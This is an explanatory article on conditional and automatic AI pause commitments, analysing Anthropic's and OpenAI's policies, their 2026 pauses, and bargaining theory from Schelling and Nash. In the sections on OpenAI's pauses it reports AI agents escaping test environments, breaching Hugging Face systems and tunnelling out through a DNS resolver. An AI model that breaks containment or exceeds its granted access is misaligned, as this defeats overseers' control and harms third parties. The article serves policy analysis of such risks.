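# Conditional and automatic pause commitments in AI development agreements

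## What is a conditional or automatic pause commitment?

A conditional pause commitment is a promise that an AI developer or a government will stop or slow the training of its most advanced models if and only if a stated condition is met. The condition might be that rivals stop too, that a model fails a safety test, or that negotiations run past a deadline. The commitment is automatic if it takes effect without a new decision, so someone has to act to prevent the pause rather than to start it. AI companies have made a few conditional commitments, most of them loose, and researchers have drafted stricter versions for companies and for states.

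Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, provides a useful example in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The essay is mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input. Near the end, Favaro and Clark say they want verification systems, which would let each side check, by means it trusts, that the others are doing what they promised. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so as well.

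The trigger here, meaning the event or measurement that sets the commitment off, requires both that the means of verification exist and that the other leading developers are slowing or stopping. Favaro and Clark did not name those developers or say how many would be enough, though they wrote that a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced labs in more than one country. The action is to "slow down or temporarily pause", which could mean as little as a slightly longer schedule. There is no adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether the trigger has occurred, so Anthropic is left to judge for itself whether its rivals have stopped. There is also no release condition, which would set out what must be true before the pause ends. Favaro and Clark were aware of these gaps and wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

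With the words "We expect that we would", the company predicts its own conduct but does not promise it. An article in Lawfare described the sentence in somewhat stronger terms, as a market leader declaring itself prepared to halt development of its most lucrative products if competitors verifiably did the same.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a much smaller commitment on 30 November 2026. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) attacked the promise as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and Reuters noted in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. The wording of the commitment is nearly complete,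 however, because it specifies a trigger, an action and an end date. It omits only who decides which models advance the frontier.

### What a pause in training would stop

A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at least as capable as the best existing ones. Thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model that determine its output. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. Engineers commonly measure the size of a run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, so a FLOP total is a convenient legal threshold.

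Pausing such training runs does not stop people from using existing models. In Scott Alexander's imaginary dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a US–China pause explains that both countries would slow the training of new AIs but continue inference, the running of existing ones.

The wording of a commitment determines what else stops. In August 2026, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs and tests continued. The company acted after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an evaluation, and after early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra,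 might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

Anthropic's measures that autumn applied to other stages of development. It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and separately stopped the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. A pause on release keeps a new model from the public, but does not by itself prevent the developer from training further models or using the unreleased one to help train them.

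Even a complete ban on large training runs would not freeze AI capabilities, because researchers can still find better algorithms that produce a stronger model on the same hardware. This is why the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) restricts some research as well as training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that chips also keep accumulating during a pause that both sides honour, so a side that later cheats in secret needs less time to reach the capability level at which development was paused.

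The terms "moratorium" and "pacing" are easily confused with conditional and automatic pause commitments. A moratorium is a temporary stop to an activity, which one party can declare or several can agree. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without necessarily stopping training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He stated explicitly that this did not mean halting model training.

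### Why a developer that fears the risk may not stop alone

Several companies may each believe that the next generation of models is dangerous, and prefer that everyone stop rather than that everyone continue, yet none of them stops. A company that stops alone loses revenue and its place among the leading developers, and it does little to reduce the danger because the others train the models anyway. If the others are less careful, its absence may make matters worse. If every company reasons this way, they all continue. Social scientists call this a collective action problem.

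Favaro and Clark applied the argument to their own company. They wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who the front-runner is, and "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make slowing down possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

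A company can sometimes pause on its own despite this pressure. When OpenAI paused part of its training in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that the company "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later acknowledged that a pause in September had hurt the company competitively. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) adds that they cited that pause as an example of how hard it is to hold back without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. A company near the front can evidently withstand a stop of some weeks, but the collective action problem is most severe when the stop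 is indefinite.

Some reluctance to pause has little to do with rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. A verified pause in every country would address only the first reason. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore asked him whether he would want a pause that included all relevant parties. This matters because a promise to stop if others stop can only persuade people who would like everyone to stop.

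AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what AI companies have promised, recommends conditional commitments for actions that are good if every frontier lab takes them but costly and ineffective if only one does. It says a lab should commit to taking such an action if it is assured that all the others will too, and should explain how it could get that assurance. Companies will be tempted to leave out the explanation, but without it a developer can put off acting indefinitely, and still keep its promise, by remaining unconvinced that the others will act.

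### Five kinds of commitment

A reciprocal pledge is a promise to pause if named others, or enough others, verifiably pause too. For example, company A might promise to halt its next frontier training run within 30 days of an inspector confirming that B and C have halted theirs. Anthropic's June statement is a weak form of this pledge. The obvious difficulty is a holdout, a party that has not agreed to pause although the others need or want it to. If the pledge requires everyone to pause, a single holdout keeps everyone training.

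Other commitments depend on the technology rather than the competition, and call for a pause if a danger appears. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the standard form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. The capability could be helping a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose safeguards are ready on time never has to pause. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work. Other developers are told and pause related work, and no one resumes until precautions are in place.

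Parties can also agree in advance on a default outcome that takes effect if their talks fail by a deadline. The default can be a pause. For example, if the United States and China have signed nothing by the end of 2027, both might have to stop all training runs above a set number of FLOP. This gives the side that profits most from speed a reason to sign something, but a side that wanted a pause all along can get one by stalling. The default can also be that both sides drop the temporary limits they have been observing. In that case, the side that fears a race has to make the concessions, and a side that expects to win can wait for the deadline to pass. The strength of these incentives depends on what each party stands to lose.

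A developer can instead pause first and resume if nobody follows, for example by stopping frontier training today and restarting in six months unless a rival has also stopped. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends such a plan. The lab halts its frontier training runs, with or without small-scale capabilities research, defines the pause to suit its own teams, and moves staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. Irving also doubts that a promise to pause later is always easier to obtain than an immediate pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions.

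The final type of commitment releases a party from restraint if a rival defects. For example, two countries might agree to limit training, with either free to drop the limit once the other breaks it. Unlike a reciprocal pledge, under which everyone keeps training until the others stop, this arrangement starts with everyone restrained. Anthropic's policy now has a looser condition for release, since a competitor need not have broken any promise. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) recounts that the company promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous, then weakened that pledge early in 2026, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

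A snapback clause is another way to deal with defection. It restores suspended penalties unless a vote to keep them suspended passes, which penalizes the defector without requiring the other parties to give up their own restraint.

### How automatic is automatic?

Any of these commitments can be more or less automatic. The least automatic form is a stated intention, which leaves the whole decision for later. Examples include Anthropic's June statement and Amodei's remark that "we would stop" if the company ever stopped believing AI could be built safely.

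A duty with discretion obliges a party to act but lets it judge whether the condition for acting has been met. For example, Anthropic has said that it will extend its pretraining delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. An outside adjudicator narrows this discretion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a scheme in which developers each sign an agreement with the same auditor and commit to pause certain work when the auditor reports that their own or a competitor's model has failed its tests. The developers would no longer decide whether the trigger had occurred, but they would still have to carry out the pause themselves.

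A more automatic kind of commitment takes effect unless someone stops it. OpenAI has a small one inside its research operation. Software inspects what its models do during training and testing, and passes suspicious activity to automated investigators. If an alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, Help Net Security reported, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff still have to carry out the pause themselves, but the default when they are in doubt is to stop, whereas under an ordinary duty they would usually discuss the matter further.

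A physical or technical mechanism would remove even that step. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above an agreed threshold by combining technical containment, hardware tracing and regulatory authority. The button is a design that depends on components and political agreement the paper's conclusion leaves unresolved.

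Table entries that name a company, a person or a work refer to the cases above. The rest are invented examples of each combination.

| Kind | Stated intention | Duty with discretion | Runs unless stopped | Physical or technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if others pause | Anthropic's June 2026 statement | Stop once satisfied that named rivals have stopped | Inspector's report starts a pause unless all parties object | Data centres block large runs while rivals' meters show none |
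| Pause if a danger appears | Amodei: "we would stop" | If-then commitments, as Carnegie Endowment describes them | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Chips halt a run at a FLOP limit |
| Fixed consequence if talks fail | A minister says a cap would follow | Governments must then choose a cap | A cap written in advance starts on the day | Chip licences expire on the day |
| Pause now, resume if nobody follows | A lab says it may restart | Board reviews rivals' conduct after six months | Pause lapses on a set date unless a rival joins | A time lock on the computing cluster |
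| Release if a rival defects | A state says it would feel free to resume | Each party judges whether a breach is serious | Limits lapse 30 days after a breach unless the parties renew them | Locks open when a rival's locks fail |

The invented entries towards the right of the table assume triggers that can be checked by measurement or inspection. Checking a date or a FLOP count takes little judgement, but deciding whether a model is dangerous or a rival has really stopped takes a lot, and someone has to make that decision before a clause can take effect automatically.

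An automatic pause also applies only while the commitment is in force. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to each new frontier model without a fresh decision, but Amodei describes it as an experiment, not a permanent commitment, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. A company that wrote such a rule for itself can withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

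## What have AI developers promised to do if conditions are met, and did they keep to it?

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. It expressed concern that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

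Under the charter, OpenAI would have stopped because a rival was winning, whereas a developer under a reciprocal pledge stops because its rivals do. The race would have ended with one developer still in it. OpenAI alone had to judge whether the condition was met. This meant estimating the rival's chances, which is difficult from outside, and deciding whether the rival was "value-aligned". The charter does not define that term, and companies that compete for the same customers and researchers seldom view each other so favorably.

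For some years OpenAI counted the clause among its safeguards. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it with the cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 the company published new principles that omitted the promise, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The charter was still online in June with the clause in it, so it is unclear whether the promise stands. OpenAI does not appear to have ever declared the condition met. Someone could have argued by June that it was, since Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-focused lab, was warning that AI able to build its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", but OpenAI continued to compete with Anthropic.

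### Promises tied to a company's own models

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if it became able to train a model requiring safeguards it did not have, it would pause until it had them. The policy sorted Anthropic's models by what they could do into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level came with security measures and conditions on release. Anthropic ran the tests and decided what the results meant, and its board could amend the policy.

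The policy was tested publicly in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the third level of safeguards. That level covers models that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic had the safeguards ready, so it switched them on and released the model without a pause. An if-then commitment should work this way, because the prospect of a delay gives the company a reason to prepare in time. The episode does not show what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had been late.

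In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, made a similar promise at a Seoul summit held by the British and South Korean governments. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. These promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, were voluntary. Each company set its own thresholds and judged its own models, though it agreed to consider outside views where appropriate.

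Companies made the Seoul promise to two governments, so a company that abandons it breaks its word to them, whereas it can rewrite its own policy without anyone's agreement. The promise makes no exception for what rivals do. Even so, it seems to have had little influence on later decisions. When OpenAI slowed its work in 2026, it published three posts explaining why, and all three cite the company's own safety framework without mentioning Seoul.

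### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a document first published in December 2023. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under it: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

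In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In self-improvement, a model is Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it can produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

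The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do, and senior management can accept or reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and no outsider has a vote. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written down what adequate safeguards would be. A separate rule then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Zach Stein-Perlman, who founded AI Lab Watch, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

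The 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to loosen its rules if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company's wording, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment in public, assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

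The reasoning is that once a dangerous system is available to everyone, withholding a second one prevents little further harm. This is often true for a single company. But if every developer adopts the same clause, the others can lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. The requirement to announce any loosening is the best protection against this, since it gives critics something specific to object to. In its posts on its 2026 slowdown, OpenAI announced no such loosening and described stricter controls instead.

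Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the unilateral commitment to pause from its policy. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns of risks* (2026), the company said it would stop withholding models that might be dangerous once competitors had nearly caught up. OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's revision applies even if a rival is just close behind. In a tight race a rival nearly always is, so the remaining commitment would bind Anthropic only if it had a comfortable lead.

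Four months later Anthropic published the argument that best explains the change. Favaro and Clark wrote that a slowdown would probably be good if it could be made effective, but one that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the original promise and already had well-funded rivals. By 2026 it had more to lose by keeping the promise. The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which Anthropic had agreed not to develop a model whose risks it could not bring below its own thresholds, whatever its competitors were doing. The company can avoid that conflict only by setting the thresholds high enough that it can keep its models' risks below them.

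### Did a written rule require OpenAI to stop?

OpenAI's framework had its first serious test in July 2026. Between the 11th and 13th, OpenAI's agents ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

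OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It restored a restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then went through the other workloads one at a time. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to late July. OpenAI did not answer when Reuters asked when the pause had begun, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*.

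No published OpenAI rule clearly required the two-week pause. The framework requires a halt based on a model's capability, so an escape does not trigger one. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but most of the activity came from an internal research model of about the same scale. OpenAI had rated Sol High, one level below the point where development must stop. The framework also requires proper security controls while a High model is in development, so a company that discovers its controls have failed arguably has to stop until it fixes them. OpenAI did not make this argument in its August post. It presented the pause as its own decision and wrote that it wanted to "take the time necessary" to meet its standards.

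Sam Altman described OpenAI's slowdown as keeping a promise. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) quoted him as saying "We always said we would take action" if the company felt that capabilities were outstripping safety. The promise may well be sincere, but it has no trigger that anyone else could check and no specified response.

Astra, OpenAI's upcoming model, had no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of tests it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. This triggered the written rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

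To its credit, OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, but it paused only the activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On 18 August some training and evaluation of Astra was running under those requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained on hold. Whether this satisfied an instruction to "halt further development" depends on whether the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI had written them itself within days, and no outside body ruled on whether they met that standard. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for such assessments. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

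The large reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Four days after restarting it, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. In the same post, the company concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI had some evidence for this. In tests modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These are real improvements on the tests OpenAI chose, but about one in twelve harmful requests still got past Astra's own refusals and would have to be stopped by other safeguards.

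On 20 September another agent escaped during a test of its ability to search for information. It was not supposed to have internet access, but it found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. Kahn reported that it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and making further deliberate attempts to break the system. That is a clearer condition for resuming than the company had given in August, but OpenAI would still judge for itself whether to resume, as it had when it approved the restart of the large run about three weeks before the new escape. Kahn concluded that the steps taken after the Hugging Face incident had been insufficient.

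Most of the security specialists quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* welcomed the August restrictions. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, did not think frontier companies could be trusted to police themselves. He said the companies had been warning everyone else for more than a year that safeguards were needed but had not put them in place. Nick Mo of Ridge Security Technology objected that freely downloadable models already had similar capabilities, so restricting legitimate customers made the situation harder.

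OpenAI wrote in August that the pauses had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. It also said it would revise the framework to cover training more fully. Events had shown why this was needed, but it meant the company was planning to rewrite its rules while using the most important one for the first time.

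### What the companies pledged in 2026 and what they only endorsed

During the same months, company leaders called for the industry to slow down, and these appeals were easy to mistake for promises. Headlines about Anthropic's June essay said the company was urging other labs to pause. Fortune (2026) reported more precisely that Anthropic advocated a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. In the essay, Anthropic firmly committed to researching verification, holding discussions with governments and other companies, and publishing what came of them. On pausing, it said only how it expected to act.

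The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is also an endorsement. When it listed 1,386 names, the signatories included Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* asks only for tools that would let the world slow down if it chose to, though an AFP report carried by ARY News described it as a petition for government support of a coordinated slowdown.

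None of the signatories bound their company to do anything. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", although OpenAI did stop some of its training for two weeks that summer. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved, which would have made the signatures more like a pledge.

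Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, contains both pledges and endorsements. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He said he changed his mind about speed because AI was advancing much faster as it started to help build its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, provided researchers spent it on making models behave as intended.

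Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, some of which he expected to be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei reported in November that the evaluators had begun work. This promise was the easiest to keep because it did not require Anthropic to slow down. It may still matter a great deal later if evaluators can tell rivals whether a company has really stopped.

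His second essay, published at the end of November, turned the proposals into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had taken what he called first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and hoped to formalise the steps over time. The most definite step is the 14-day wait described earlier. The rest of the pacing proposal depends on a law that Congress has not passed.

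Other leaders supported slowing down without committing their companies to it, so they could sincerely back coordination and still keep training until it arrived. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was one of the prominent figures who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Elon Musk backed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month halt to AI development and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI used the competitive disadvantage of their September pause as an argument for shared standards.

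### Was it marketing?

CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* reported that Anthropic, which a funding round had valued at $965 billion, confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days before it published its June essay. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out the close timing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the industry, called the essay a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" that was "perfectly timed for the IPO", according to *What's Happening Now*. The economist Luis Garicano suspected a more specific commercial motive. He argued that models anyone can download threaten the profits of companies like Anthropic, and that a frightened government might ban such models and allow only trusted developers.

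The timing by itself proves little. Anthropic had been warning about AI risks for years, and a company about to sell shares does not obviously benefit from telling investors that it might stop making its main product. Marcus's point is harder to answer. An offer to pause once the world has a verification system requires nothing of Anthropic until one exists, and only four months earlier the company had dropped a promise that could have constrained it.

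Anthropic's conduct in the autumn is better evidence of sincerity, because postponing a pretraining run and holding back general releases are expensive for a company that makes its money by selling new models. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He also admits the difficulty in its strategy: a safety-minded company has more influence on the others when it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field.

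### Which promises took effect

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is the clearest case of a written trigger for stopping development that a company reached and acknowledged. OpenAI stopped part of the work before it was certain, then resumed on its own authority within weeks. By September it had not declared its self-improvement threshold met, although Amodei was writing that self-improvement had begun across the industry. Only OpenAI has the measurements, so it is hard to say how near that threshold was.

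Anthropic rewrote its 2023 promise when competition was making it harder to keep, and before it had visibly forced a halt to training. OpenAI left its charter clause out of its new principles when a rival might plausibly have started to qualify under it. Neither company needed outside permission. Under such promises, the developer most tempted to continue can also change the terms.

Several of the pauses had no clear basis in an earlier promise. OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer and its second halt in September both followed escapes that its framework had not listed as reasons to stop. About nine months after removing its duty to pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining. Developers evidently can stop for a few weeks after an incident alarms them, and they have done so more readily than their written rules required. But their rivals could not have counted on these pauses or planned their own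 restraint around them. Anthropic's June offer was supposed to give them that assurance, but it depends on a worldwide verification system that nobody had built by December.

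## Why would a consequence fixed in advance make a rival more willing to agree?

A developer deciding whether to sign a pause agreement compares it with what it expects to happen without one. If it expects to do better without a deal, it will refuse, however reasonable the terms are. A rival that commits in advance to how it will respond to a refusal can make refusing less attractive without improving its offer.

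*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), illustrates this with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both figures. If the buyer just says he won't go above $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth. The buyer gains from limiting his own choices, because the seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

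### Two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to race or pause. A higher number means the developer values that outcome more.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Without commitments, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they paused together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

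Now suppose A tries to set a good example by announcing that it will pause if talks fail. If B signs an agreement, both pause and B gets 3. If B refuses and races, A pauses anyway and B gets 4. B therefore does better by refusing, which leaves A with 1, its worst outcome.

A could instead announce, "I'll pause if you do, and otherwise I'll keep racing." If B refuses, both race and B gets 2. If B agrees, it gets 3, so agreeing is now the better choice. A offers the same pause as before, but B can no longer get 4 by racing alone.

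This only works if B believes A. A's threat to continue is easy to believe, because A would rather race than be the only one to pause. Its promise to pause is harder to believe, because once B has paused, A could race and get 4 instead of 3. Schelling analysed a game with the same structure and concluded that if the players move in turn, one can safely go first as long as the other can bind itself to hold back. If they move at the same time, both must be able to make enforceable promises. B could therefore stop first if it trusted A to follow, though A would also need a way to check that B had stopped.

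A penalty can make A's promise credible. Racing alone is worth 1 more to A than a mutual pause, but if breaking its promise would also lose A something worth 1.5, cheating would leave it with 2.5 instead of the 3 it gets from a mutual pause. Schelling pointed out that the right to be sued benefits companies in the same way, because nobody would lend to or sign a contract with a company that could break its promises without penalty.

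Another solution is to divide the promise into parts. In Schelling's example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, and each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they alternate small contributions, neither risks more than one small contribution at a time. Developers could similarly pause for two weeks at a time, each renewing only if the other had kept to the previous pause. This would limit what a developer loses by trusting a cheat, unless two weeks of secret training were enough to gain a decisive lead.

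A developer that greatly fears a race has the opposite problem, because its threat to race is hard to believe. Suppose A thinks a race between two developers is so dangerous that it values that outcome at 0, less than the 1 it gets from pausing alone. B can work out that A will pause if B races, so B races and gets 4. Schelling showed that, in a similar game, a player in A's position can get the cooperative outcome only by binding itself to race if the other races and pause if the other pauses, against its own preference in both cases. A company that publicly warns about an AI race therefore makes its threat to join one less believable, unless its conduct shows that it would race. Anthropic has largely avoided this problem because it has continued to compete while issuing its warnings.

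No reciprocal promise will persuade a party that prefers racing to a mutual pause. Suppose B expects to win the race and values racing at 3.5, while a mutual pause is still worth 3 to it. Under the promise "I pause only if you do," B gets 3 by agreeing and 3.5 by refusing. B refuses even if it believes the promise, so making the promise more credible doesn't help.

For B to agree, someone has to change the payoffs. A gains 1 when a race becomes a mutual pause, and B loses 0.5. If the numbers stand for money, A could pay B any amount between 0.5 and 1 and both would be better off. Schelling noted that a concession on another issue can serve as payment if the parties negotiate both issues together, and that payments between competing firms may be evidence of illegal collusion. A government could also make racing less valuable to B, for example by taxing large training runs.

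### How the default outcome affects the terms

Even developers that both want a pause have to agree on how long it lasts, what work it covers and who bears the losses. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash analysed how two parties would divide the gains from an agreement. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. His solution is the deal that maximises the product of their gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what the two parties get with the deal and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they would get without one.

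For example, suppose A and B have 10 units of benefit to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. The solution gives them 5 each. If A could get 4 without an agreement while B still got nothing, the solution would give A 7 and B 3. A gets 2 more units because it has a better alternative, even though it never has to use it.

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory to cases where the parties can use threats to influence what happens if they fail to agree. A threat improves a party's terms if the threatened outcome would hurt the other side more. In the example, if A would lose 1 unit and B would lose 3 without an agreement, the solution gives A 6 and B 4. If each would lose 3, they would get 5 each again, although both would have more to lose by failing to agree. A default that stopped all frontier training would therefore favour a company with a steady income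 from other products over one that depended on its next model.

In some negotiations, one side makes a single proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this choice in local votes on public budgets, where spending goes to a fixed level if voters reject the proposal. Voters who dislike that level will accept a budget well above the one they would have chosen, which gives the official who writes the proposal considerable power.

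The same reasoning applies to the length of a pause. Suppose a government wants a six-month pause, and dislikes one that is too long as much as one that is too short by the same amount. If rejecting a proposal means no pause at all, it will accept anything up to 12 months. If the default is a four-month pause, it will accept only up to eight. A moderate default therefore guarantees some restraint if talks collapse, but makes it harder to negotiate a longer pause. People who want a long pause have to judge how likely a collapse is.

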